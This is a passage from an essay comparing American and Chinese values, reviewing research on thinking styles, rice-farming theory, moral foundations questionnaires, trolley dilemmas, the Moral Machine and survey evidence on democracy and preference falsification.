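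Oyserman and colleagues described the effects of culture on thinking style as large, meaning a *d* above 0.7. But their review covered studies published by 1999, and small student samples could have exaggerated the effects, especially if journals preferred positive results. The difference in how people group things now looks better supported than the difference in how they view scenes, partly because researchers have also found it between regions of China.

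### Did rice farming make southern China more collectivist?

A comparison of two countries can't show what caused a difference, because they differ in so many ways. Thomas Talhelm, an American psychologist, looked for a cause within China, where the south traditionally grew rice and the north grew wheat. Rice paddies need shared irrigation, and neighbours have to flood and drain their fields at the same time. A family that flooded too early would anger everyone around it, as Talhelm explained in Vermont Public's *Rice Theory* (2014). Wheat needs less labour and less coordination. The theory is that generations of rice farming made people more collectivist, and that the culture outlived the farming. It could help explain why some Asian societies have stayed communal after becoming rich, according to Scientific American's *Does Rice Farming Lead to Collectivist Thinking?*

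Talhelm and colleagues tested 1,162 Han Chinese students in a 2014 study. Students from rice provinces grouped objects by relationship more often than those from wheat provinces and were less willing to punish a friend who had behaved dishonestly. The students also drew themselves and their friends as circles. Those from wheat provinces drew themselves about 1.5 millimetres larger than their friends, while those from rice provinces drew the circles about equal. In earlier research, Americans had drawn themselves about 6 millimetres larger. On this test, the difference between wheat and rice provinces was about a quarter of the difference between Americans and the rice provinces. So even if the theory is right, rice could explain only part of the gap between the countries.

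Critics replied that north and south China differ in other ways too, such as climate, wealth and history. The original study had partly addressed this by comparing neighbouring counties along the border between rice and wheat farming, where it found similar differences. But families or their ancestors had still chosen where to live, so different kinds of people may have settled on each side.

*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) reports a better test. In the 1950s, the Chinese government sent people to two state farms about 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in northern China. The farms had similar climates and soils, but one grew rice and the other wheat, and the workers didn't choose which farm they went to. Among 234 people tested from the farms, the rice farmers showed less individualism in their drawings, more loyalty to friends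 over strangers and more relational thinking than the wheat farmers.

This makes it harder to argue that collectivist people chose to grow rice. But it doesn't rule out other causes, because there were only two farms. A difference in management, or in who had moved in since the 1950s, could look like an effect of rice no matter how many people the researchers tested.

The tests can also be criticised. A difference of a few millimetres in a drawing reveals little about how someone would treat other people, and the loyalty test used an imaginary business deal. But indirect tests avoid some of the problems with questionnaires, since few people would guess what the circles measure. The loyalty test also involves a real moral choice between standing by a friend and applying the same rule to everyone.

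If farming did shape these habits, they no longer seem to depend on it. Talhelm's *Is Rice Farming Still Shaping The Way People Think?* reports that newcomers came to think more like locals over time, and that regional differences are often larger in big cities, where hardly anyone farms. People probably pick up the habits from teachers, friends and colleagues.

### Which of these differences are values?

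Thinking styles aren't values, because someone who pairs the monkey with the banana hasn't said that anything is good or important. But they can still affect decisions by changing what people believe. After an industrial accident, an analytic thinker may blame the operator and a holistic thinker the working conditions, so they may favour different laws although both want fewer accidents. Better evidence about the accident could settle that disagreement.

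Experiments also suggest that thinking styles change more easily than values do. In one common method, people read a paragraph and circle either words like "I" and "me" or words like "we" and "us", which briefly draws their attention to the self or the group. Oyserman and Lee (2008) combined many such experiments and found moderate effects on thinking but only small effects on values. The difference in thinking is unlikely to be a fixed trait of a people, since such a short task can partly reproduce it.

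How people weigh their own interests against their group's is a matter of values. If a woman turns down a job she wants so that she can care for her parents, better information may not change what she thinks is right. On attitude scales, Americans and Chinese seem to differ moderately in these priorities, mostly over duty and harmony. But the questions are mostly about relatives, friends and colleagues. Someone who favours relatives at strangers' expense could get the same collectivism score as someone who feels a duty to all of humanity, though they would want very different things from a powerful country.

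## Do Americans and Chinese judge right and wrong differently?

Moral psychologists study a wider range of judgments than the scales of individualism and collectivism cover. They compare countries mainly by giving people questionnaires about general moral concerns, such as compassion and respect for authority, or by describing an imaginary emergency in which someone will die whatever happens and asking who it should be.

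### What moral foundations are

The best-known questionnaires come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, evolution has prepared people everywhere to develop a few kinds of moral intuition, and each culture builds on them in its own way. One such intuition is that some things are pure and others polluting. In a study from the 1980s, Indian Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, though most Westerners would see nothing wrong with either.

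The original theory had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality, because people who agree that pay should be fair may disagree about whether that means equal pay or pay that matches effort. Its revised questionnaire, MFQ-2, has six statements for each of the six foundations. People rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well).

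| Foundation | Concern | A typical statement, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Preventing harm and suffering | Compassion is among the most important virtues |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal shares | The world would be better if everybody earned the same |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or effort | Harder workers should end up richer |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group | Children should learn to be loyal to their country |
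| Authority | Respect for leaders and traditions | Obeying one's parents is a virtue |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation | Chastity is a virtue |

Across 19 countries, people who wanted equal shares were, if anything, slightly more likely to want hard work rewarded as well. The average correlation between equality and proportionality was 0.21.

The names of the scales can mislead. The statements that correlate most strongly with the loyalty scale are all about loyalty to one's country, and a statement about the loyalty of a sports team's members hardly correlates with it. A high loyalty score therefore mainly indicates patriotism. One equality statement is that society would have fewer problems if incomes were equal, which is partly a belief about facts. Several care statements are about feelings, such as the pain of seeing someone's needs ignored. Two people who help others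 equally often could answer these differently because one talks about emotions more readily.

Psychologists also disagree about whether these six are the right list. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a rival framework that ties morality to seven ways of cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery.

### Can the questionnaires compare countries?

In early comparisons using the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from 2011, people in Asia scored higher than Westerners on loyalty and purity and only very slightly higher on care, fairness and authority. But the respondents in Asia were all volunteers who had found an American research website and answered in English, so they can't have been typical of Asia.

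The questionnaire also did badly in tests of measurement invariance. Atari and colleagues report that its 20-question version failed such a test across 27 countries. The participants were mostly students, including 307 in mainland China. In each of the first nine countries examined, including the United States, the answers didn't separate cleanly into five foundations. The researchers then tried a looser model, which ran successfully in China and five other countries. But when they required the same strength of concern to produce the same answer in each country, the model no longer fit the data. An index of fit that should ideally be above 0.95 fell from 0.87 to 0.62. A gap between two countries' averages on that version could easily come from how the questions work in each country rather than from a difference in people's values.

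*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol et al., 2019) used the same short version and found the five foundations in 30 societies, both Western and non-Western. However, the strength of the link between particular questions and the foundations differed between the two groups. In the equation for measurement invariance given earlier, λ varied, which makes even correlations hard to compare. The two studies disagree about whether the five foundations are distinct everywhere, but neither justifies comparing national averages.

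MFQ-2 is an improvement, partly because its designers tested it in several countries while developing it. They tried out 116 statements in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and dropped those that worked poorly. They then gave the remaining statements to 3,902 people in 19 other countries and counted how often a country's expected answer to a question (τ) was out of line with the rest. By a common rule of thumb, up to 25 percent of these answers can be out of line.

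| Foundation | Share of τ values out of line |
|---|---|
| Care | 5% |
| Proportionality | 11% |
| Authority | 17% |
| Equality | 22% |
| Loyalty | 25% (24.6) |
| Purity | 40% |

The purity scale fails the test, and the loyalty scale only just passes. Most of the trouble with purity came from Argentina and Chile, so the scale might work well enough for Americans and Chinese, but nobody can assume that it does, because neither the United States nor China was among the 19 countries. Japan was the only one from East Asia. If the results extend to Americans and Chinese, comparisons between them are most reliable on care, reasonably reliable on proportionality and authority, and doubtful on loyalty and purity.

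Even a scale that passes can reflect response styles. Of the 19 countries, Japan had the lowest average on five of the six scales and Egypt had the highest on five. Egyptians may have stronger moral concerns of almost every kind, including for both equal shares and unequal rewards, but it seems at least as likely that Japanese respondents avoid the top of the scale. Japanese people no longer look indifferent to morality when their concerns are compared by order instead of strength. Proportionality and care come first for them, and equality comes last. Care and proportionality are also the top two in New Zealand.

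### How the American and Chinese samples answered

The American and Chinese answers come from an earlier stage of the project, in January 2021, when 515 Americans and 517 Chinese rated a longer draft of the questionnaire. A survey company recruited them online and matched each sample to the national population by age, gender and education, but online panels miss people who rarely use the internet. With samples this large, chance would usually move a standardized difference by no more than about 0.12, so moderate gaps should be visible.

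The supplement to Atari and colleagues shows the gaps between countries on each scale in graphs, not in a table of effect sizes. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same people's answers to study whose answers language models resemble. It adjusted each person's ratings for that person's own average and spread, so the results show people's priorities but not how much they care about morality overall.

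The clearest difference was in care. Americans rated the care statements higher than those for any other foundation, while Chinese participants rated them about as high as their own average and gave high ratings to loyalty.

If the difference in care is real, it matters for the value of an AI future, because concern for suffering could affect how a powerful country treats people who can't defend themselves. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The adjusted ratings are relative, so care can rank lower for Chinese participants just because they feel more strongly about their country. Agreeing with the care statements also means describing oneself as compassionate, which modest people may hesitate to do. Like the World Values Survey's statement about the good of society, the care statements don't specify whether foreigners count.

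Careless answers may also have affected the results. Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Chinese participants may have disagreed with each other more, or more of them may have answered without much thought, despite questions meant to catch this. Random answers would pull each foundation's average score toward the middle and make any Chinese priority, including care, harder to see.

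Religion could also explain part of the gap. In the 19-country study, people with no religion scored lower than Christians on all six foundations, including care (3.72 versus 4.03). Far more Chinese than Americans are non-religious. If religion is the cause, an American atheist might answer the care questions much as a Chinese atheist does, and the gap would shrink as Americans became less religious.

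High Chinese loyalty is easier to believe, since Chinese schools teach patriotism and the loyalty scale is largely about patriotism. In the United States, loyalty also has a political meaning that it may lack in China. Americans' answers to MFQ-2 formed two clusters, one containing care and equality and the other containing the remaining four foundations, which roughly matches the division between liberals and conservatives. In 16 of the 19 other countries, including Japan, all six foundations formed a single cluster. An American might take strong loyalty as a sign of conservatism, but in most countries someone who scores high on loyalty is likely to score high on care too.

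Moral values also vary within China. *Validation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with three Chinese ethnic groups* reports significant differences between the Han, Uygur and Tibetan groups in its sample of 761 people, but it used the older questionnaire, whose problems could also affect these comparisons.

Dolan reports on a larger study that compared language models' guesses with the answers 90,802 people in 48 countries gave to questions about six moral foundations. The researchers adjusted the results for each country's age and sex distribution. But these participants also answered online, and they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their compatriots, which would tend to make countries look more alike.

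### Judgments of particular acts

Interviewers for wave 7 of the World Values Survey asked more concrete questions about right and wrong. People rated whether each of 19 acts can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Haslett and colleagues adjusted these answers in the same way as the MFQ-2 ratings, so the results show how harshly each public judges each act relative to the others.

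Chinese respondents judged homosexuality and casual sex more harshly than Americans did, and abortion and divorce somewhat more harshly. They were more lenient about corporal punishment and about claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. They also rated the death penalty as highly justifiable compared with the other acts.

As the answers about God and homosexual neighbours also showed, the Chinese public combines fairly strict views about sex with very little religion, so secularization in China hasn't been enough to produce Western sexual attitudes. This makes it harder to predict Chinese citizens' views on a new moral question from their views on an old one. An American who approves of corporal punishment and the death penalty is probably a conservative, so we could guess that person's view of abortion or God with some success, but the same guess about a Chinese person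 would often be wrong.

As with the death penalty, factual beliefs may explain some of the disagreement about corporal punishment, since a parent who hits a child may think it helps the child. Factual beliefs seem less likely to explain most of the disagreement about homosexuality, although some people think that it harms families or that people choose it.

### Would they sacrifice one person to save five?

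Philosophers devised the trolley problem to test when it is right to cause one death in order to prevent several. Psychologists mostly use three versions:

- **Switch:** a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one.
- **Loop:** the side track curves back to the five, and the trolley will stop before reaching them only because it hits the one person.
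- **Footbridge:** the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

The same number of people die in each case. In the switch case, the one death is a side effect of saving the five, who would still live if the side track were empty. In the other two cases, the death is the means of saving them. The footbridge case also requires someone to push the victim by hand.

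Edmond Awad and colleagues published the largest comparison in 2020, with answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries. Averaged across countries, 81 percent accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72 percent in the loop case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, including the US and China. Americans accepted the sacrifices at rates fairly close to these averages, while Chinese respondents accepted them at rates well below.

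Those 70,000 people chose to visit a website about moral dilemmas, but Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö found a similar gap in 2012 among about 3,000 randomly selected people in the United States, Russia and China. In the switch case, roughly 80 percent of Americans and about half of Chinese approved of diverting the trolley. In the footbridge case, just under 40 percent of Americans and just over 20 percent of Chinese approved of pushing the man. If willingness to sacrifice follows a bell curve in each country, these gaps correspond to a *d* of about 0.8 for the switch and 0.5 for the footbridge, which is at least as large as the gaps on attitude scales of individualism and collectivism.

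A vote on the switch case would pass easily in the United States and come close to a tie in China, while a vote on the footbridge case would fail in both countries. So although both publics rank the cases in the same order, the difference in how strongly they support each action would change some decisions but not others.

In 2014, Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford gave British and Chinese participants a version of the dilemma with real consequences in the laboratory. The Chinese participants were less willing to sacrifice one person's interests for those of five others, and less likely to consider it right. In a second study, the difference was larger when less than a life was at stake. None of the participants were American, but the result makes it less likely that the gap appears only in answers to hypothetical questions.

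Chinese people are less willing than Americans to sacrifice an individual for the majority, the opposite of what one might expect from a collectivist culture that puts the group first. This is evidence against the fear that, in a Chinese-led future, the Chinese public would welcome a system that treated individuals as expendable. It doesn't rule that out, because the trolley cases only cover what individuals do, and people often hold officials to different standards. Someone who would refuse to push a stranger off a bridge may still accept a government policy that leads to deaths.

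### Why might Chinese respondents be more reluctant?

Awad and colleagues base their explanation on relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones. Earlier experiments showed that people tend to trust someone who refuses to sacrifice an innocent person more than someone who calculates that five lives outweigh one. A friend who makes that calculation might one day sacrifice you. Where relationships are hard to replace, people have more to lose by seeming untrustworthy, so they may learn to reject such sacrifices. Countries with low relational mobility did accept sacrifice less, especially in the East.

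The correlation is real, but it doesn't show that the explanation is right. Neighbouring countries share religions, histories and laws, so 42 countries provide far fewer than 42 independent tests. The theory could also be used to predict the opposite. Where people can easily leave, everyone has to keep attracting friends and partners, so they have good reason to show that they are trustworthy. The main study of relational mobility also recruited people through Facebook, which the Chinese government blocks on the mainland, so applying its results there means extrapolating from places like Taiwan and Hong Kong.

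Other explanations are at least as plausible. Some people may think it wrong to interfere with fate, or may see a clearer line between killing someone and letting someone die. Fear of blame could matter too. In 2007 a Nanjing court ordered a man to pay part of an injured woman's medical costs, though he said he had only helped her, and many Chinese took the case as a warning against getting involved. If fear of blame explains much of the gap, the gap would reflect beliefs about courts and strangers more than values, and better laws might reduce it.

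Individualism itself seems to explain little. In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues repeated a set of American trolley experiments with more than 27,000 participants in 45 countries and found no strong link between individualism or collectivism and people's judgments. The experiments described sacrificing one person to save five, and varied whether this required physical force and whether the victim's death was the means of saving the others. People in all the groups of countries, Eastern ones included, found the sacrifice less acceptable when it required physical force. In the United States and other Western countries, force mattered more when the death was also intended as a means, but the evidence for this pattern was inconclusive in Eastern and Southern countries.

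The aversion to using physical force on a victim may therefore be close to universal. Philosophers tend to doubt that it should matter much morally, since the victim dies whether or not force is used. If they are right, the aversion is a bias that Americans and Chinese share, and reflection might weaken it in both groups.

### Whom should a driverless car save?

The Moral Machine is a website that Awad and other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed and asks them to choose whether it stays on course or swerves, with different characters dying in each case. The website randomly varies nine features of the characters, including how many there are, how old they are, and whether they are crossing the road legally, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

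In the 2018 paper on the results, which covered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, the effect of a feature is the difference between two probabilities:

effect of youth = (chance that visitors spare the young) − (chance that visitors spare the old)

Worldwide, visitors spared the young over the old about three times out of four, and the larger group over the smaller about as often. Both effects were close to 0.5, the difference between 75 percent and 25 percent. Visitors spared people who were crossing legally about two times out of three, an effect of about 0.35. Their strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets.

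The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their preferences were. The United States fell into a Western cluster with most of Europe, and China into an Eastern one with Japan, Taiwan and several mainly Muslim countries, such as Indonesia and Pakistan. A Southern cluster contained most of Latin America. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two.

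Chinese visitors were less inclined than Americans to favour the young, which fits a tradition of respect for elders. They also put less weight on saving more lives. This agrees with the trolley results, but the two aren't fully independent because the 70,000 trolley answers came from visitors to the same website. Visitors from both countries still tended to save more lives, save the young and spare people who were crossing legally, though the strength of these three preferences differed between the countries.

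Neighbouring countries in the same cluster can still differ. Compared with people elsewhere, Japanese visitors leaned toward protecting pedestrians and Chinese visitors toward protecting the car's passengers. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because more people there ignore traffic rules. If so, this difference may fade as institutions improve.

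Collecting many decisions doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. Visitors found the website through news stories and social media, and were mostly young, educated men. If Chinese visitors to an American university's website were unusually cosmopolitan, the real gap between the two publics would be larger than the measured one. Differences in age or profession between the two countries' visitors could also distort the measured gap.

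The forced choices are another problem. Visitors couldn't say that the car should ignore age or social status, so people with slight and strong preferences could give the same answer. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose equal treatment in 2020, most participants wanted driverless cars to disregard features such as age, sex and status. A weaker Chinese preference for the young might therefore mean greater respect for the old, or a greater wish to treat everyone equally. Those two values would lead a country to make different rules.

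## What do Chinese and American citizens mean by democracy?

In wave 7 of the World Values Survey, 90 percent of Chinese respondents and 84 percent of Americans called democratic rule a good thing, according to Zhong and Inglehart. Most Chinese also think they already have it. When asked to rate how democratically their country is governed from 1 to 10, 79 percent of Chinese respondents chose 6 or higher (World Values Survey, 2023), compared with 59 percent of Americans (World Values Survey, 2024). The averages were about 7.2 and 6.1, a standardized difference of 0.5. Yet V-Dem, which collects experts' ratings of political systems, ranked China 174th out of 179 countries and regions for democracy in 2021.

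Other surveys find the same thing. In 2008, interviewers for the Asian Barometer, a series of national surveys across Asia, asked 5,098 people in mainland China what kind of government they had. *The battle of ideas and discourses before democratic transition* (Lu and Shi, 2014) reports that only 1.3 percent said it was not a democracy. In a 2014 survey of more than 4,000 urban Chinese, over 80 percent expected China to be as democratic as the United States in the near future (Dickson, 2016).

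Nira Data's *Democracy Perception Index 2025* (2025) averages people's ratings of their own country on eight subjects, including elections, free speech and the rule of law. China scored 3.1 out of 5. The United States scored between 2.6 and 2.9, based on its absence from both the top five and the bottom five in the Americas. China scored high again in the 2026 edition, mainly for the rule of law, civic education and peaceful transfers of power, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2026). The 2026 edition warns that such ratings may reflect what people hear from state-controlled media. Some Chinese respondents may also have held back criticism, though researchers disagree about how many do.

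Pew Research Center (2026) found that 30 percent of Americans were satisfied with how their democracy was working, down from 37 percent a year earlier.

### Choosing between parts of democracy

People who say they want democracy may want different things, so researchers ask them to choose between its possible components. In 2008 the Asian Barometer's interviewers in China read out five pairs of statements and asked which in each pair was more important to democratic politics. Each pair set a procedure or a freedom against a government that listens, looks after people's interests or appoints good leaders.

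| Procedure or freedom | Alternative | Chose the procedure or freedom | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive elections for leaders | Government considers people's interests | 37% | 46% |
| Freedom to criticise the government | Government pays close attention to people's opinions | 11% | 73% |
| Majority rule by popular vote | Government considers the majority's interests | 10% | 72% |
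| Several organisations compete for power | Government listens to other organisations | 11% | 59% |
| Leaders chosen strictly by votes | Leaders appointed for ability and character | 38% | 39% |

The rest had no opinion. Respondents were almost evenly split between choosing leaders by vote and by appointment, but few put the freedom to criticise ahead of a government that listens.

These answers are hard to interpret because most of the pairs offer a choice between a means and the end it is supposed to serve. Someone who wants free speech because it makes governments listen might still choose a government that listens over free speech, and an American could easily do the same.

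Later waves of the Asian Barometer used four questions in which respondents chose the most essential feature of democracy from a list of one procedure, one freedom, one aspect of good government, and one aspect of social equality. For example, the choices might be free and fair elections, the freedom to express political views, a government that doesn't waste public money, and a smaller gap between rich and poor.

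*Voices from within* (Yang, Zhou and Chu, 2024) examines the 2015 and 2019 rounds of the Chinese Social Governance Survey, a national survey that asked people to choose what democracy means from lists of options. It finds that the answers depended heavily on which options were listed. In 2015, free and fair elections was the most popular choice on a list that also included narrowing the gap between rich and poor and not wasting public money. In 2019, when basic necessities and clean politics replaced those two options, it was much less popular. On another list, which was the same in both years, the overall balance between procedures and results hardly changed. This suggests that much of the apparent shift probably came from the change in options rather than a change in people's views.

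Interviewers can avoid this problem by asking people to define democracy in their own words, but then many give no answer. The table combines the available Chinese results. The first two rows are from the Asian Barometer and the last two from the Chinese Social Governance Survey.

| Date | Question | Procedures and freedoms | Results, such as living standards and equality | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
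| Early 2000s | Own words | 25% | – | Over 40% |
| 2008 | One choice from four | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| 2015 | Own words | 36% | 12% | 48% |
| 2019 | Own words | 32% | 14% | 50% |

The earliest figures come from The Wilson Quarterly's *China's Confucian Democracy*, which describes the 25 percent as answers that match Western ideas of democracy. The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the questions and the way answers were sorted changed. Yida Zhai's study of four waves of the Asian Barometer is a better comparison. According to Yang and colleagues, Zhai found that procedural views became more common between 2008 and 2016 and overtook views based on results.

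Even that finding depends on what counts as a procedure. Yang and colleagues included consultation, in which officials ask for people's opinions before they decide. Lu and Shi treated a government that pays attention to people's opinions as the alternative to democratic procedures. The two studies reach opposite conclusions about what most Chinese people mean by democracy partly because they classify similar answers differently. Few people in 2015 or 2019 mentioned elections, but many mentioned freedom of speech.

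### How the American answers compare

Wave 7 of the World Values Survey provides the closest comparison with Americans. Respondents rated how essential various things are to democracy, from 1 to 10, and could rate all of them highly. The table shows Zhong and Inglehart's figures for the percentage who chose 6 or higher.

| Essential to democracy | China | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
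| People choose their leaders in free elections | 78% | 82% | 95% |
| Civil rights protect people from oppression | 88% | 76% | 85% |
| The unemployed receive state aid | 86% | 48% | 88% |
| The government taxes the rich and subsidises the poor | 57% | 49% | 76% |

Chinese and American respondents were about equally likely to call free elections essential to democracy. The largest gap was over aid for the unemployed. Germans agreed with the Chinese on this, so people in democratic countries can also see welfare as part of democracy. An American may support unemployment benefits without thinking of them as part of democracy, so the gap doesn't show that Americans care less about the unemployed.

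The two publics may also understand the words differently. Wenfang Tang, a contributor to Zhong and Inglehart's book, explains that in China's elections, lower-level delegates vote for the legislators at the next level up, and the competition is mostly within the Communist Party. A Chinese respondent could consider such elections free enough.

The contrast is bigger when people have to choose one answer. In 2025, Nira Data asked people for the single most important purpose of democracy. The top answer was improving living standards and wellbeing in China, and protecting individual rights and freedoms in the United States. But living standards also came first in just over half of the 100 countries surveyed, including Japan, Australia, Ireland and Spain. A year later, they came first in 62 percent of countries.

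### A Chinese tradition of government for the people?

Some scholars think Chinese people have a different idea of democracy, rooted in Confucian thought. Its core is *minben*, the doctrine that the people are the foundation of the state. Under this doctrine, rulers must look after the people's welfare and listen to them, but the people don't choose the rulers or limit their power. Tianjian Shi, a political scientist at Duke University, contrasted this "guardianship" view with liberal democracy in *The Impact of Culture on Understandings of Democracy* and argued that cultural norms affect which view people hold in both mainland China and Taiwan.

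If people judge democracy by a guardian's standards, a government that delivers growth and order will look democratic to them. In the 2008 data, Lu and Shi found that people who leaned toward the guardianship view rated China as more democratic, as did people who put the group before the individual and those born in the 1940s or earlier. *Democratic Assessment Colored by Understandings of Democracy* (Lu 2021) found that people who define democracy by its procedures were more critical of China's democracy and more favourable to America's. So part of the gap between Chinese and American ratings comes from what people mean by the word.

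It is less clear that the Confucian tradition explains why people hold the guardianship view. Older people grew up closer to Confucian customs, but also under different schools and governments, so their answers don't isolate the effect of Confucianism. In 2019, only 14 percent of respondents defined democracy in terms of *minben*, while half offered no definition. Zhong and Inglehart also conclude that Chinese views of democracy are not very different from those in other countries, after accounting for China's level of development. Tang disagrees and sees a distinct "democratic authoritarianism", in which people want both democracy and a strong leader who protects their welfare.

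### Misunderstanding and propaganda

Welzel and Kirsch (2017) argue in *Democracy Misunderstood* that in many countries without democracy, most people who say they support it misunderstand it in authoritarian ways, and that this helps keep undemocratic governments in power. The published version (2018) is milder, and describes authoritarian ideas that mix with liberal ones and often overshadow them. Kruse, Ravlik and Welzel (2017) add that people who expect little of democracy tend to overrate their own government. Where that happens, they argue, widespread support for "democracy" can be support for authoritarian rule.

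The Chinese government has tried to influence what "democracy" means. It lists democracy among its official "core socialist values", and since 2019 Xi Jinping has described China's system as "whole-process" democracy. Lu and Shi, who also accept the cultural explanation, conclude that the Party has used schools and the media to spread the guardianship view. Tang found that people who get political news from official media are more satisfied with Chinese democracy, while those who get it from social media are less satisfied. Propaganda could explain this, but people who already like the government may simply prefer its news.

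Other evidence counts against the idea that most people just repeat what they are told. Fewer than 5 percent of respondents in 2015 and 2019 gave answers that Yang and colleagues classed as authoritarian, such as the Party's slogan of "democratic centralism". Freedom of speech was a common answer even though the government restricts it. More educated people were more likely to mention liberty and less likely to mention *minben*, which is hard to explain if people learn the guardianship view mainly in school.

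"Misunderstanding" democracy can also mean either using the word differently or being mistaken about the government. Someone who uses "democracy" for any government that serves the people isn't wrong about China merely because political scientists use the word differently. But that person would be wrong if the government served people badly and censorship hid it. Better information could correct that mistake, and it would change people's beliefs rather than their values. One way to separate the two kinds of misunderstanding is to avoid the word. The Loop's *Understanding democracy without the 'D-word'* describes a method of asking Chinese people instead about government of, by and for the people.

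### Do Americans put democracy first?

A third possibility is that most people everywhere care mainly about results, and Americans give more liberal answers because they learned them at school. If so, we would expect Americans to give up democratic rules fairly readily when the rules conflict with something else they want.

Many Americans would still vote for their preferred candidate if that candidate took an undemocratic position. In 2020 the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik published an experiment in which Americans chose between imaginary candidates. Some candidates took undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported that party. When a Democrat faced a Republican, only about 3.5 percent of voters abandoned their preferred candidate for taking such a position. The rest may still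 have valued democratic rules, but some may have thought the other party was a greater threat to democracy, and others may have cared more about taxes or abortion.

Americans' satisfaction with democracy also depends on their party. In 2025, with a Republican president in office, 60 percent of Republicans were satisfied, compared with 37 percent of all Americans. Both parties live under the same constitution, so people were probably judging who governed and how, as well as the rules. Most Americans seem to regret what has happened to their system rather than reject it. In 2026, 68 percent told Pew Research Center that American democracy used to be a good example for other countries but had not been in recent years, and only 7 percent said it had never been one.

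Americans are not much more hostile than Chinese people to strong leaders. In wave 7, 66 percent of Americans and 57 percent of Chinese said it was bad to have a leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. Only about a third of people in democratic South Korea said so. *Public Preference for Strongman Rule in China* found that Chinese support for such a leader was moderate by world standards between 2001 and 2018. The gap on military rule was wider, with 81 percent of Americans and 57 percent of Chinese calling it bad.

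Rule by experts has American supporters too, especially among the young. *From Democracy Promotion to Democracy Attraction* (Hannah 2019) cites a Pew finding that 46 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 would prefer to be governed by experts. This is close to the guardianship view, though the guardians would be chosen for their expertise rather than for Confucian virtue.

### Ends and means

People who only want leaders to serve the public well see the choice between electing and appointing them as a question of means. Others value elections as an end because they think people have a right to choose their government, even if another system would govern them slightly better. To tell these views apart, we would have to ask people whether they would still want elections if appointed leaders served the public equally well. Lu and Chu come close to this in *Understandings of Democracy*, which studies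 how people in 72 societies trade off democracy's value in itself against its practical benefits.

Much of the disagreement about elections seems to be about means rather than goals. Both publics want a government that listens to people and looks after their interests, and most people in both countries call free elections essential. Chinese respondents have seen decades of rapid growth under an unelected government, while Americans learn that unchecked rulers abuse their power. Evidence about how well each system works could bring their views closer if people in both countries could get it and discuss it freely.

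The disagreement over the relative importance of liberty, security and material welfare is more clearly about ends. The two countries' top answers about the purpose of democracy fit their opposite choices between freedom and security in the World Values Survey. Circumstances still explain some of the difference, since a person with little money may put living standards first without thinking freedom matters less in principle.

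The distinction would matter more if AI greatly improved government. People who want elections only because they produce good leaders would have no reason to keep them if unelected officials advised by AI could govern better. The American evidence suggests this could weaken support for elections in the United States as well as in China.

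## Can political answers given in Chinese surveys be believed?

In wave 7 of the World Values Survey, 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted their national government a great deal or quite a lot. A figure like that could mislead for several reasons. People may hide their views out of fear or politeness. They may answer sincerely but hold their views only because schools and state media taught them what to think. Researchers also can't ask some questions in China.

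Each problem affects the comparison with Americans differently. If Chinese respondents hide their views, the measured gap between the countries is wrong. If the state formed their views, the gap is real, but it may last only as long as the state keeps teaching those views. If no survey asks about a topic, any gap on that topic goes unmeasured.

### How list experiments work

Preference falsification means stating a view one does not hold, in public or to an interviewer. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term to explain why the Soviet Union declined so rapidly.

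Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people overstate their support for the government. Respondents are split into two groups at random. The control group sees three harmless statements, and the other group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, without saying which ones. If the control group averages 2.0 and the other group averages 2.6, the extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.6, so about 60 percent of people agree with it. If 90 percent say they agree when asked directly, about 30 percent of people are overstating their support.

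One weakness of the method is that its estimates are imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, and counts that typically vary by about 1, chance alone can move the result by 9 percentage points either way. Asking all 2,000 people directly would reduce that to about 2 points.

The list also doesn't protect everybody. Someone who agrees with none of the four statements has to answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support Xi. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing harmless statements that few people would all reject together. In face-to-face interviews, some respondents count on their fingers, so the interviewer can see which statements they agree with. People who think the government is watching may also not trust the method. Research from 2026 found that even subtle signs of monitoring can suppress political opinions.

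Careless answers can cause errors in the other direction. Suppose 90 percent of people really support Xi, but some respondents answer "two" whichever list they see. Their answers don't rise when the list gets longer, so they look like non-supporters. If 28 percent of respondents did this, the estimate would fall from 90 to 65 percent even if nobody was hiding anything.

### How much do people overstate their support?

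Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey in 2012–13, with face-to-face interviews and a nationally representative sample. He found almost no concealment. Later studies, which recruited people online, found much more.

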